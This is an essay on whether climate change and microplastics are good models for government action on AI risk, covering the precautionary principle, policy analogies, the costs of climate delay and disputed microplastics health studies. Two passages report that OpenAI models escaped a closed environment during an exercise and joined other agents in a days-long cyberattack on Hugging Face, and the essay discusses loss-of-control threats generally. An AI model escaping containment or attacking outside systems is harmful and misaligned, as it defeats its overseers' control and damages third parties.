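# Climate change and microplastics as models for government action on AI risk

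## What the comparison claims, and the background it assumes

People debating how governments should treat advanced AI often compare it with climate change, and sometimes with plastic pollution. In October 2023 Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company Google DeepMind, said that the world must take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change and must not delay its response as it had with climate change, according to DailyAI's *DeepMind’s CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* (2023). In June 2026 David Sacks, a former White House "AI czar", argued against heavy regulation by saying that "AI has become the new climate change", as Fox Business reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

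Both men use climate change as a model for when and how governments should act on a new problem. They draw opposite lessons because they interpret the history differently. Hassabis thinks governments moved too slowly on warming, while Sacks thinks officials used a supposed climate catastrophe to justify intervention.

### The argument in four steps

Advocates of early action on AI seldom write their argument out in full. It runs like this:

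1. Scientists could foresee the harm from warming, or from plastics, before it was undeniable.
2. Governments waited, and waiting made the harm larger or harder to undo.
3. Advanced AI is like those cases in the respects that made waiting costly.
4. Governments should therefore act on AI before the harm is undeniable.

Warming fits the first two steps well. On 23 June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that "the evidence is pretty strong that the greenhouse effect is here". *Trump, Nukes, AI, and Civilizational Suicide*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, recalls that the panel added that the world still had time to respond, then goes straight from that hearing to AI as the next threat. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, published its first report in 1990. Annual emissions are now more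 than 50% higher than they were then, according to *The Lesson for AI From Climate*, a July 2026 essay in Savage Minds.

Microplastics fit the comparison less well than climate change does, because researchers are still working out how much the particles harm people. An argument based on microplastics therefore has to rely more on how long they last than on proven harm.

Critics who think climate scientists exaggerated reject steps 1 and 2. They say the forecast harm was too high and delay did less damage than advocates claim. Sacks also rejects step 3, because he sees very little evidence of danger from AI. Step 3 also raises the question of whether the evidence for AI risk is comparable to the evidence for climate change. Hansen could cite a physical mechanism and a temperature record, while people who warn about AI have to rely on other kinds of evidence.

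Step 3 also has critics who are more worried than the advocates. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) blames climate denial for dangerous delays by governments, but suggests that AI may leave less room for delay. It likens warming of a few degrees over a century to a "soft takeoff", in which AI's abilities grow slowly enough for people to react. If they grow faster, climate change is too slow to be a good model.

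One can also accept the first three steps and still resist the fourth, because a government that waits learns something, and what it learns may be worth more than the harm it allows by waiting. Disputes about climate treaties come after these steps and concern what "act" should mean once a government has decided to do so.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes part of the case for precaution as a kind of induction from experience. On this reasoning, regulators often disregarded early warnings, such as those about asbestos and lung disease, and people suffered for it. But a list of neglected warnings that proved right leaves out the warnings that came to nothing. This omission weakens the whole argument, because without those cases nobody can tell how often such warnings deserve belief.

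### Urgency, institutions and persuasion

People can use the comparison to justify urgency, design institutions or persuade others, and it can work for one of these purposes but not another.

By 2026 Hassabis still wanted action on AI risk soon, but he no longer modelled the institution on a climate body. In 2023 he had wanted to start with something like the IPCC and later add bodies modelled on the physics laboratory CERN and on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. By early 2025 he saw climate as a discouraging precedent. "Just look at climate," he told Axios (2025), citing a decline in cooperation between countries. In July 2026 he proposed a watchdog answerable to the US government, with power to screen the most advanced models (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

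The Savage Minds essay accepts that AI is urgent but goes further, dismissing the new UN scientific panel on AI as "almost certainly useless". It argues that three decades of excellent IPCC reports did not bring emissions down. That doesn't show the reports were useless, because nobody knows what emissions would have been without the IPCC. Still, a person can consistently believe that governments waited too long to act on climate and that the bodies they eventually built are poor models for governing AI.

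A single difference between the two problems can support one lesson from climate policy and weaken another. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, finds both cautionary lessons and possible models in climate policy, but notes that AI development moves faster. That speed makes delay more harmful, which strengthens the case for urgency, but it also makes slow treaty negotiations a worse model to follow.

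The comparison persuades listeners who already believe that governments neglected the climate. Sacks could use it as a criticism because he expected his audience to believe something else. Whether it wins over more people than it puts off depends on the public and has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

### Carbon dioxide, plastics and the fears about AI

Sunlight passes through the atmosphere and warms the ground and the sea, which give off heat as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide absorbs part of that radiation and sends some of it back down. People add carbon dioxide to the air by burning coal, oil and gas, which contain carbon that had been underground for millions of years. Plants and oceans take up roughly half of what people emit, and much of the rest stays in the air for centuries.

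Temperature therefore tracks total emissions to date more closely than it tracks any one year's emissions. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021) describes the relation between cumulative carbon dioxide emissions and warming as nearly linear. Halving emissions slows warming, but holding the temperature steady at any level requires net zero emissions, which means removing as much carbon dioxide as the world adds. Many of the changes that emissions cause, especially in oceans, ice sheets and sea level, are irreversible for centuries to millennia, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021).

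Microplastics are pieces of plastic smaller than five millimetres. Manufacturers make some at that size, as pellets or beads, but most come from the wear of larger items such as tyres, synthetic clothing and packaging. They break down very slowly and are too small and scattered for anyone to collect. Even if factories stopped making plastic, the litter already in rivers and seas would keep breaking into more microplastics.

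Carbon dioxide and microplastics are both stock pollutants, which means that they accumulate, so the harm depends on the total that people have released and continues after the releases stop. This matters for step 2 because the effects of delay last longer when a pollutant breaks down slowly. Suppose a factory releases 10 tonnes of a substance each year and runs for ten years longer than it should. If half of the substance in the environment breaks down each year, practically none of the extra 100 tonnes remains fifty years after the factory closes. If only 1 per cent breaks down each year, about 58 tonnes remain. Real carbon dioxide does not decline at one fixed rate, but the same point applies.

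Climate change and microplastics are also examples of an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders and that its price does not include. A driver pays for petrol but not for the flood risk that the exhaust adds elsewhere. The standard remedy is to include that cost in the price. Governments endorsed this remedy in Principle 16 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), under which the polluter should in principle bear the cost of pollution. The idea applies fairly easily to AI, since a company that releases a risky model collects the revenue while people who never bought the product share the danger.

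Advanced AI risk is the chance of severe, large-scale harm from highly capable AI systems. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), a consensus paper, lists malicious use, an irreversible loss of human control and large-scale social harms.

Misuse means a person uses AI to do damage. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes from a 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives cyberattacks and bioterrorism as examples. Loss of control means a system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and they cannot stop it. A limited case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a closed environment during an exercise and joined other AI agents in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a technology firm. The attack lasted for days before the firm raised the alarm. Gradual social damage means jobs disappear, or people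 hand one decision after another to machines, and no single change is bad enough to make a government step in.

Some researchers think AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They disagree widely about how likely that is.

The comparison suits some of these fears better than others. Gradual social damage builds up much as carbon does, but an attack with an engineered virus could do its harm within weeks, and there might be no rising trend to measure beforehand. AI also has no obvious equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide, so an advocate who calls it a stock pollutant has to say what accumulates. Two candidates are the models that companies have published, which nobody can withdraw, and society's growing dependence on AI systems.

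### The precautionary principle

If governments are to act before they have proof, as in step 4, they need a rule for acting under uncertainty. Environmental law has such a rule, the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms.

The weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action. This applies only when the threatened damage is "serious or irreversible" and the measures are cost-effective, and states need only act "according to their capabilities".

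The strong form came six years later, when about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists from the United States, Canada and Europe met at the Wingspread conference. SEHN's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* drops the requirement that damage be serious or irreversible. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even when science has not fully established cause and effect. It also moves the burden of proof from the public to whoever proposes the activity, and calls for an open process that weighs the alternatives, including doing nothing.

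The two forms lead to different policies on AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) relies on reasoning close to the Rio version. It accepts that scientists have not agreed on the probability of extinction, and argues that international law obliges states to reduce the risk anyway. Lawyers still debate how far the principle binds anyone. In *Humanity must adopt safeguards on AI before it gets out of control*, the environmental campaigner David Kyler invokes Wingspread and wants the proponents of AI to carry the burden of proof. Read strictly, that means developers could not release a system until they had shown that it was safe, which is roughly how the US Food and Drug Administration treats new medicines.

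Critics charge that the precautionary principle is either vacuous or irrational, a dilemma the philosopher Daniel Steel describes in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Hardly anyone demands complete certainty before acting, so the weak form of the principle excludes very little. The strong form may exclude too much, because a rule against every uncertain threat would also forbid regulation that might itself do harm.

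The advocates' argument needs something in between. The Rio Declaration removes one excuse for waiting, but it does not establish that a particular AI law is better than waiting. To show that, an advocate has to compare the downsides of each, including the consequences of being wrong.

### How an analogy shapes the policy agenda

In *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review published by the Institute for Law & AI, AI law researcher Matthijs Maas argues that the choice of comparison matters. The review collects 55 analogies for AI and sorts them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what side effects it has. Climate change has no entry of its own. The closest entries are "environmental pollutant", which concerns AI's energy use and supply chain, and "societal pollutant", which concerns the damage AI does to online information.

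Maas traces the influence of analogies through five stages, from the invention of a technology to the courts. The third stage is the policy agenda, where an analogy can affect whether officials take up an issue. Campaigners against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines gained support by focusing on the injuries those weapons cause, but the same approach did less for the campaign against "killer robots". An analogy can also affect which groups can work together and who is given responsibility for the issue. The US military described the internet as "cyberspace", another domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space, which helped bring about a new military command.

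These effects have limits. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which some participants read about crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". Those who read "virus" favoured public-health measures more than the other group did, but most of them still preferred law and order. There is little reason to expect "AI is like climate change" to shift opinion more than this.

The climate analogy highlights slow accumulation, scientific assessment and agreement among many countries. It obscures criminals who deliberately misuse a model, since nobody emits carbon dioxide to hurt a particular victim. Maas suggests asking of any analogy which features it highlights, which it hides and what follows for regulation. He thinks an analogy can be more or less suitable for a purpose, but not wrong.

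An analogy used as a premise has to meet a stricter test, because the shared features must be the ones that lead to the conclusion. A line introducing The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026) says that "both are human-caused, both are frightening". Both points are fair, but neither makes waiting harmful. Some problems that people cause can safely wait, and many frightening things turn out to be harmless. Waiting was harmful with carbon dioxide because the gas persists, its effects lag behind emissions, and the emitters did not pay for the damage. Step 3 holds to the extent that AI shares those features or has others with the same effect. For institutions, the relevant features are different, such as how many parties must agree and whether they can check on each other.

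Some people doubt that any analogy could pass the test. Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) argues that modern AI is fundamentally new and too poorly understood to support confident comparisons. If so, neither Sacks's analogy nor Hassabis's passes, and governments have to judge AI on direct evidence alone. But a comparison that fails the test may still be useful. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and found that many of those lessons did not depend on close similarity. Some authors borrowed concepts. Others concluded that a policy which had worked for nuclear technology would probably fail for AI, and Hatz counts that as a lesson too.

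## The case for acting early, drawn from climate change

On 25 October 2023, a week before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, the Guardian published an interview in which Demis Hassabis warned against repeating the delay over climate change (Milmo, 2023, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*). He said people were already living with the consequences of the slow response to warming, and he wanted the world to act immediately on dangers such as AI that helps people make bioweapons.

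Hassabis was asking governments to act before the danger arrived. Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* reprints much of the interview, including his view that the AI systems of the time did not pose these risks but that the next few generations might, once they could plan and remember. He thought "god-like" AI was a long way off but wanted the discussion to start because he could already see the path to it. He also cautioned that no existing regulatory model was "directly applicable" to AI.

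King Charles made the same comparison a week later in a video message to the summit, but he treated the climate effort as an example to follow, whereas Hassabis had treated it as a warning. Nordot quotes the King as saying that countries had worked together "to light a path to net zero" and must "similarly address the risks presented by AI". Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that the IPCC had inspired his plan for an expert panel on AI, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

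At Davos in January 2024, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called climate change and AI existential threats and said that "we have no effective global strategy to deal with either" (World Economic Forum, 2024). He paired the two again at Davos a year later (United Nations, 2025). In 2024 he blamed geopolitical divisions for the lack of a strategy, which is awkward for advocates of early action because an early warning does not remove those divisions. By September 2026 he had turned to another precedent. ITWeb's *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate* describes a speech in which he compared AI with nuclear weapons in the Cold War, when rival powers set up ways to avoid misunderstandings and manage escalation.

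### Two dangers and an uneven response

Stéphane Chatonsky, a company director who invests in Australian AI firms, gives the most developed moral version of the argument. In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (2026), written for the Ethics Centre in Sydney, he says that humanity has identified two civilisation-scale risks at the same time and takes only one seriously. He considers this an ethical as well as a policy failure.

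As evidence, he compares the measures that exist for each risk. The response to climate change includes the IPCC, the Paris Agreement, net-zero commitments, hundreds of billions of dollars in spending and, in Australia, a legal duty on listed companies to disclose their climate risks. The response to the possible loss of human control over AI consists of a few underfunded national safety institutes, some voluntary promises by companies, and alignment researchers (people who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) few enough to fit in one conference hall. The imbalance is real, but he overstates it when he adds that nobody has to test a model for safety before releasing it. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them for serious risks.

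Chatonsky attributes the neglect of AI risk to climate change being easier to measure and discuss. Scientists can track warming with thermometers, satellites and ice cores, and governments have settled terms for discussing what to do about it. AI risk has no equivalent. He thinks this explains the neglect but doesn't justify it, because a danger that is hard to measure may still be the larger one. He accepts that the probability of losing control of AI is more uncertain than that of severe warming. But he thinks the worst outcome from AI would be even less reversible and could come much sooner, so he would treat climate as "the urgent certainty" and AI as a bet on preventing the worst.

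An opponent can accept all of this reasoning but reject its starting point. If the chance of losing control of AI is tiny, a small response is appropriate, and Chatonsky himself concedes that people may have "wildly overestimated" the danger. One reply comes from climate economics. In 2014 Martin Weitzman argued that the damage from warming has a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are much likelier than they would be under a bell curve, and that this possibility alone justified strong climate policy. *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in Resources by an energy and climate policy researcher, applies the same logic to AI, which it calls "like climate change on steroids" because the catastrophe could come within years. This is a good reason to act, but how much a government should do still depends on how small the chance is.

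Comparing the two responses as they stand in 2026 also has a problem. Governments took forty years to build the climate response, whereas most had barely thought about advanced AI before 2023. They have moved faster on AI, measured from the first serious alarm. Chatonsky could fairly answer that the time left matters more than the time since anyone started.

Not everyone who wants action on AI risk agrees that the climate response should be the benchmark. In December 2026 a columnist in Mint wrote that governments and citizens take both climate change and AI risk far less seriously than they should. The climate effort was late, which Hassabis's argument depends on, but it was also large, which Chatonsky's depends on.

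### What waiting on climate cost

In February 1979, scientists at the first World Climate Conference in Geneva appealed to governments to foresee and prevent harmful changes that people might cause in the climate. Hassabis made a similar appeal about AI in 2023. Two UN agencies set up the IPCC in 1988, and it published its first report in 1990. In 1992, governments signed a framework treaty that contained no binding emissions cuts.

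The Kyoto Protocol introduced binding cuts in 1997, but only for industrialised countries, which promised to bring their emissions about 5% below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. The United States signed but never ratified it, China and India had no limits, and the protocol did not take effect until 2005. A summit in Copenhagen in 2009 failed to produce a binding successor. In Paris in 2015, nearly every country agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, though each country sets its own emissions target.

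Emissions rose throughout this period. The world released roughly 20 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry in 1979, 23 billion in 1990, 24 billion in 1997, 35 billion in 2015 and nearly 38 billion in 2024. Temperature follows the running total, and more than half of all the carbon dioxide people have ever released from fossil fuels dates from after the IPCC's first report. The world was about 0.4°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century when the Geneva conference met, and about 1.1°C warmer in the year of the Paris Agreement. In 2024 the average for a full year passed 1.5°C for the first time. The world warmed by 0.45°C in the past 12 years alone, according to US government figures cited in Boston 25 News' *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026).

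Showing that governments' slowness was expensive requires comparing the actual history with one in which they started sooner. Sanderson and O'Neill (2020), in *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change*, did this with a model of the climate and the economy. They compared how much the world would have to spend in the most expensive year to stay under a given temperature limit if it began cutting emissions in 1990 with how much it would have to spend if it began in 2020.

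| Warming limit | Peak cost with a 1990 start | Peak cost with a 2020 start |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 15% of world GDP, in 2085 | 18% of world GDP, in 2080 |
| 1.5°C | 17% of world GDP, in 2070 | 35% of world GDP, in 2035 |

Thirty years of delay raised the cost of the most expensive year by about a fifth for the 2°C limit. For the 1.5°C limit, the delay doubled that cost and brought the most expensive year forward by 35 years, which leaves hardly any time to prepare. Sanderson and O'Neill estimate that each further year of waiting adds about half a trillion dollars to the cost of the 2°C limit and five trillion to the cost of the 1.5°C limit.

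Without the temperature limit, the starting date made little difference to the typical amount of abatement or its cost on the model's optimal path, because that path can allow more warming instead of rapid emissions cuts. The claim that delay was very costly therefore depends a good deal on whether there is a temperature the world must not exceed, and on how close the world already is to it.

Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a blog essay from spring 2023, observes that most harms from AI, such as spam, job losses and automated crime, probably get worse gradually as the systems improve. It makes an exception for the point at which an AI could escape human control, and nobody knows where that point is. The cost estimates for climate therefore support early action more strongly against loss of control, where there may be a hard limit, than against the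 gradual harms.

Governments acting early on climate would also have had poor tools. Solar panels in 1975 cost around 400 times what they did when Second Thoughts published its essay, and wind turbines and batteries were primitive. A government that had tried to abolish coal in 1979 would have faced an enormous bill and probably lost the next election. These limits did not justify waiting, because panels did not become cheap by themselves. Second Thoughts credits a messy collection of subsidies, research grants and efficiency standards, and somebody had to start paying for those while the technology was still bad. The history best supports early spending on alternatives. The nearest equivalent for AI would be research into controlling and checking the systems, which a government can fund before it knows what it will need to forbid.

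### Advice from the climate side

Second Thoughts draws a different lesson from climate policy than Hassabis does. It treats that history less as a failure than as decades of patient work that eventually made solar power cheaper than coal, and it advises people worried about AI to prepare for a similarly long campaign.

Second Thoughts argues that the immediate task is to create the conditions under which a society can manage AI risk, which includes founding lasting organisations and getting to know the people in power. It says campaigners should welcome anyone who worries about any harm from AI, much as the climate movement has room for people who worry about drought and people who worry about sea level. They should also collect small victories, describe the problem as solvable and offer people something constructive to do, because messages of doom make listeners tune out. The essay warns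 that panic is not a good strategy. Its example of how not to communicate is a 2023 article in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, who wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war, if necessary, to stop large AI training runs. Second Thoughts finds his premises at least plausible but the article hopeless as persuasion, because he skipped most of the steps an ordinary reader would need.

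The essay's best evidence for patience is the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 US law that committed hundreds of billions of dollars to clean energy. Advocacy groups had spent years working out policies and earning politicians' trust, so they were ready when Congress was willing to act. The groups were still active in July 2025, but Congress cut short many of the law's tax credits that month.

*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay from 2026, is more critical of the climate movement. Its author has spent most of a career campaigning on climate and offers five lessons from the movement's mistakes:

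1. **The movement built a cliff that wasn't there.** Many people came to think of 1.5°C as the edge of disaster, although scientists had described many separate thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 passed that mark, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost. The author sees the same habit in arguments over the date when artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human abilities across the board) will arrive, and would rather look for preparations that make sense whichever forecast is right.
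2. **It treated adaptation as surrender.** In 1992 Al Gore called faith in adaptation a kind of laziness. He had changed his mind by 2008, but measures to cope with warming arrived late and still lack money. People working on AI could likewise neglect ways to make society more resilient because they are so intent on controlling the models. Researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, have argued that such control becomes less feasible as more developers learn to build advanced systems.
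3. **It was mostly wrong about China.** Campaigners had reason to regard China as a wrecker after Copenhagen. It now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels, though it is also still the largest emitter. The author would not trust China on AI without verification, but warns against writing it off as a permanent adversary.
4. **It mistook facts and fear for persuasion.** Better graphs did not move the public, and constant alarm produced denial and helplessness. Campaigners on AI now lead with bioweapons and coups, while a survey by Anthropic found that 64% of people worried about losing jobs and 27% about AI that goes rogue.
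5. **It overestimated what a crisis can do.** Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 did not lead to action on anything like the scale of the problem. The author follows the writer Roman Krznaric, who holds that rapid change needs a disruptive movement and ready ideas as well as a crisis. AI has had a crisis of sorts, in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and it has plenty of policy proposals. It doesn't yet have a broad movement.

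The two essays agree that fear is a poor way to recruit people and that numerical targets are somewhat arbitrary. They differ on where the pressure should come from. Second Thoughts emphasises professional organisations with access to officials, while the campaigner emphasises schoolchildren, litigants and others outside the expert world, who made climate change their own issue. The Resources article gives the campaigner some support, because expert proposals were not enough. Researchers worked out sensible climate policies long ago, including carbon prices, but the US federal government still hasn't adopted many of them.

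The first of the five lessons is the hardest to apply to AI. The campaigner doubts that AI will turn from safe to dangerous overnight. If it does, because a system escapes control and nobody can regain it, a movement that taught people to expect risk to grow gradually, as it does with each fraction of a degree of warming, would have misled them.

### A slow method and a short deadline

Climate diplomacy took 18 years to get from the Geneva conference to the Kyoto Protocol and 36 to the Paris Agreement. At that pace, a campaign on AI that began in 2023 would reach its equivalents of those agreements in 2041 and 2059.

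The long campaign that Second Thoughts recommends depends on its 2023 view that the really serious risks lay in the medium and long run and that "we still have time to prepare". The essay admits that AI will probably move faster than climate change, possibly much faster. Hassabis has since shortened his own forecast, writing in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026 that artificial general intelligence was "probably only a few short years away". He may be wrong, and people who build AI have an interest in making it sound momentous. But if he is roughly right, the new organisations that Second Thoughts proposes would still be hiring staff when the danger arrived.

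Parts of the climate effort moved quickly. The IPCC produced its first report, an authoritative account of the problem, within two years of its creation, and two years later governments signed a treaty promising to address it. But the steps that changed what people burned, such as cheap solar power and national laws with money behind them, took decades. Climate change therefore offers a precedent for achieving a report or a declaration on AI within five years, but not for restraining a profitable technology worldwide in that time.

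There is still reason to hope that AI risk will be easier to address than climate change. The campaigner points out that climate change has billions of emitters, while a handful of companies and perhaps a dozen or two states decide how advanced AI develops, at least for now. Second Thoughts predicts that safety measures will cost a trivial amount compared with the trillions needed to replace the world's energy system, and notes that many AI researchers admit the danger, while few people in the oil industry did for most of the climate movement's history. But the campaigner also thinks that AI's promised benefits, such as a cure for cancer, make restraint much harder to argue for than it was with fossil fuels. Because these are all differences between AI and climate change, the history of climate policy can't confirm that a small group of companies and states would agree quickly.

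The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* (2026) describes Hassabis's proposal for a US AI standards body modeled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms police themselves under government supervision. The AI industry would pay for the body, and testing would be voluntary at first and compulsory later. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary. A single country could set up something like this in a year or two, without waiting for a treaty.

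The power to slow development might be the most important part, because it could allow time for the patient work that the climate veterans recommend. Second Thoughts similarly concluded in 2023 that either safety work speeds up to match AI or regulation has to slow AI down. But a slowdown that covers only American companies would leave their foreign competitors free to continue, and one that covers everybody needs the kind of agreement between rivals that took 36 years to reach on climate.

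## The case drawn from microplastics and other lasting pollutants

Advocates who cite climate change complain that governments were slow to act on a danger they knew about. Those who cite plastics describe a different sequence, in which manufacturers put an extremely useful new material into almost everything, and researchers start to learn what it does to people only when nobody can get it out again. A US senator in 1988 had a forecast of warming to act on, but a senator in 1950 had no forecast of microplastics and would have had to restrict plastic because it was spreading and would last, without knowing whether it did any harm.

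### From billiard balls to the bloodstream

Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* (2026) starts its history in the late 1860s, when billiards was so popular that ivory was running short and manufacturers turned to celluloid. Bakelite, the first fully synthetic plastic, came in 1907. Plastic production quadrupled during the Second World War, the food industry began using plastic packaging afterwards, and scientists noticed plastic debris in the Sargasso Sea in 1972. Researchers had found plastic in the stomachs of seabirds in the 1960s, but according to the article, this gave nobody an obvious reason to expect microplastics in human brains sixty years later.

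The article describes AI as being at an early stage of the same process. Search engines have added AI features that users cannot remove, phones come with assistants switched on, and almost 65% of Americans do not recognise when they are using AI. Because people can hardly avoid a product they don't notice, the article argues that consumers' choices are unlikely to keep AI out of the places where it does more harm than good. It recommends that legislators decide early which uses are worth having. Its model is the EU's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier systems and bars those that don't meet them from the European market.

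Most of these examples show that AI is hard for users to avoid, not that it is hard to remove. Google could take AI off its search page tomorrow, but no company can take plastic out of the Mariana Trench. The article's argument about dependence is stronger. If college graduates can no longer write an essay without AI, withdrawing the software does not restore that skill.

### Forever chemicals and asbestos

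PFAS are a large family of synthetic chemicals used in raincoats, food packaging and many other products. People call them forever chemicals because they hardly break down. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on AI policy, recounts how toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont noticed around 1961 that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers. They later found evidence linking PFAS to birth defects and prostate cancer, but the company suppressed it. Public research took decades to catch up, and by then the chemicals were in water supplies and people's blood.

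The essay predicts that some harms from AI will build up like those from repeated low doses of poison. If a hiring program rejects an applicant outright, the applicant can complain about that decision. A program that ranks certain applicants slightly lower every time may do as much damage over hundreds of applications, but none of them can identify a job they lost because of it. Researchers sometimes call this build-up accumulative risk. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with chemicals, since they may show that exposure raises the rate of a cancer without being able to say which patients would otherwise have stayed well.

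Discussing health care, Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who studies the internet, said, "I think of machine learning kind of as asbestos" (Berkman Klein Center, 2019). He meant that it turns up all over the place although nobody remembers installing it, and that any bad effects may appear when it is too late to remove it all. The Berkman Klein Center (2020) gives his example of a hidden defect: students at MIT changed a few pixels in a picture of a cat, and Google's image software identified it with complete certainty as guacamole. A hospital could use a program with a defect like that for years before a scan exposed it. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Intellectual Debt* (2019), Zittrain says that people build up a debt in the meantime by relying on answers that keep proving right without knowing why.

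The writer Cory Doctorow makes the same comparison but fears nearly the opposite, that the damage will come from losing AI after society has reorganised itself around it. According to Go Make Things' *AI is the asbestos of the web*, he thinks AI cannot do most people's jobs but that salesmen will persuade employers it can. When the investment bubble bursts and the unprofitable models go offline, the workers who knew how to do those jobs will have left.

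Asbestos and PFAS are strong precedents for the harm of delay, because doctors have established that they make people ill. Cancers caused by asbestos typically appear decades after exposure. Britain banned the last types in 1999, and past exposure still kills about 5,000 people there every year. But people chose both examples after the harm was known. The case against the sweetener saccharin, by contrast, weakened with further research. The Delaney Clause, a 1958 provision of American food law, forbade any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals at any dose. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed banning saccharin because of tests on rats, but Congress blocked the ban. In 2000 the government removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens, after researchers had found that the tumours arose through a process that occurs in rats but probably not in people.

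*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* discusses the Delaney Clause in its account of how American regulators got into trouble in the 1970s. Several agencies were producing very different estimates of risk from the same studies because they made different assumptions about low doses. In 1983 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences recommended, in a report known as the Red Book, that scientists assess how large a harm is and how sure they are of it, and that officials then decide openly how much of it the public must accept. The essay calls for the same separation in AI, where outsiders often cannot tell how much a developer's choice of test determined its conclusion that a model is fit for release.

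*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* acknowledges that chemicals are easier to regulate in some respects. The number of chemicals is fairly limited, and radiation behaves the same way from year to year, whereas a small adjustment can change how safe an AI model is. Regulating systems that write and summarise also raises questions about free expression that regulating solvents does not.

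### What researchers know about microplastics and health

Microplastics have become the most familiar of these comparisons, though the evidence that they harm people is the weakest. Much of the alarm comes from two human studies.

In a 2024 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, Raffaele Marfella and colleagues examined fatty deposits that Italian surgeons had removed from patients' neck arteries, then followed 257 of the patients for an average of almost three years. The deposits of 150 patients contained polyethylene, the plastic in carrier bags, and 31 of those also contained measurable PVC. Thirty of the 150 had a heart attack or stroke or died, compared with eight of the 107 patients whose deposits had no detectable plastic. After the team adjusted for age and other differences, the risk was about 4.5 times as high in the group with plastic, but with so few events the true ratio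 could plausibly be anywhere between 2 and 10.

In the second study, *Bioaccumulation of microplastics in decedent human brains*, Nihart, Garcia and colleagues (2025) measured plastic in the livers, kidneys and brains of people who had died in New Mexico, with 20 to 28 people for each organ and year. The median brain sample contained 3,345 micrograms of plastic per gram of tissue in 2016 and 4,917 in 2024. The 2024 figure is about 0.5% of the brain's weight, or roughly seven grams in a whole brain, which headlines compared to a plastic spoon. Livers and kidneys from 2024 contained less than a tenth as much per gram. Twelve brains from people with dementia had a median of 26,076 micrograms per gram. Nihart and colleagues did not conclude that plastic causes dementia, because the disease shrinks the brain and weakens the barrier that keeps particles out, which could itself cause the higher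 reading.

Both teams relied on the same instrument. It heats a sample until the molecules break apart, then sorts the fragments and identifies them by mass. Polyethylene is a long chain of carbon atoms, like much of the body's fat, so the two can leave similar fragments. Rauert, Charlton and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Efficacy of Pyrolysis–Gas Chromatography–Mass Spectrometry for Nanoplastic and Microplastic Analysis*, tested the method on human blood. They developed a procedure to remove the interfering material, but some of it still registered as polyethylene. They concluded that the method is currently unsuitable for measuring polyethylene or PVC in biological samples. Those are the two plastics that Marfella's team reported.

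A measurement error of this kind could produce a link with heart attacks by itself. Deposits high in fat are more likely to rupture and cause a stroke, so if the instrument counted some fat as polyethylene, the group "with plastic" would have contained more patients already in danger. Nobody has shown that this happened, and Marfella's team also saw jagged particles under an electron microscope. Critics also complain that the team did not test blank samples, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Scientists question high-profile microplastics studies after contamination concerns*. A blank goes through the same handling as the real samples but should contain no plastic, so any plastic found in it must have come from the laboratory. Blanks are necessary because syringes, pipettes and the tubes that hold the tissue probably shed plastic too, according to The Independent's *New study challenges claim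 about microplastics in the human body*.

Monikh, Materić and colleagues (2025) formally critique the brain study in *Matters arising*. They argue that the chemical bath left too much tissue undissolved, and that leftover fat then registered as polyethylene. This would explain why brains, which are much fattier than livers or kidneys, seemed to hold so much more plastic. The critics also suggest that rising obesity could explain the increase in measured plastic between 2016 and 2024.

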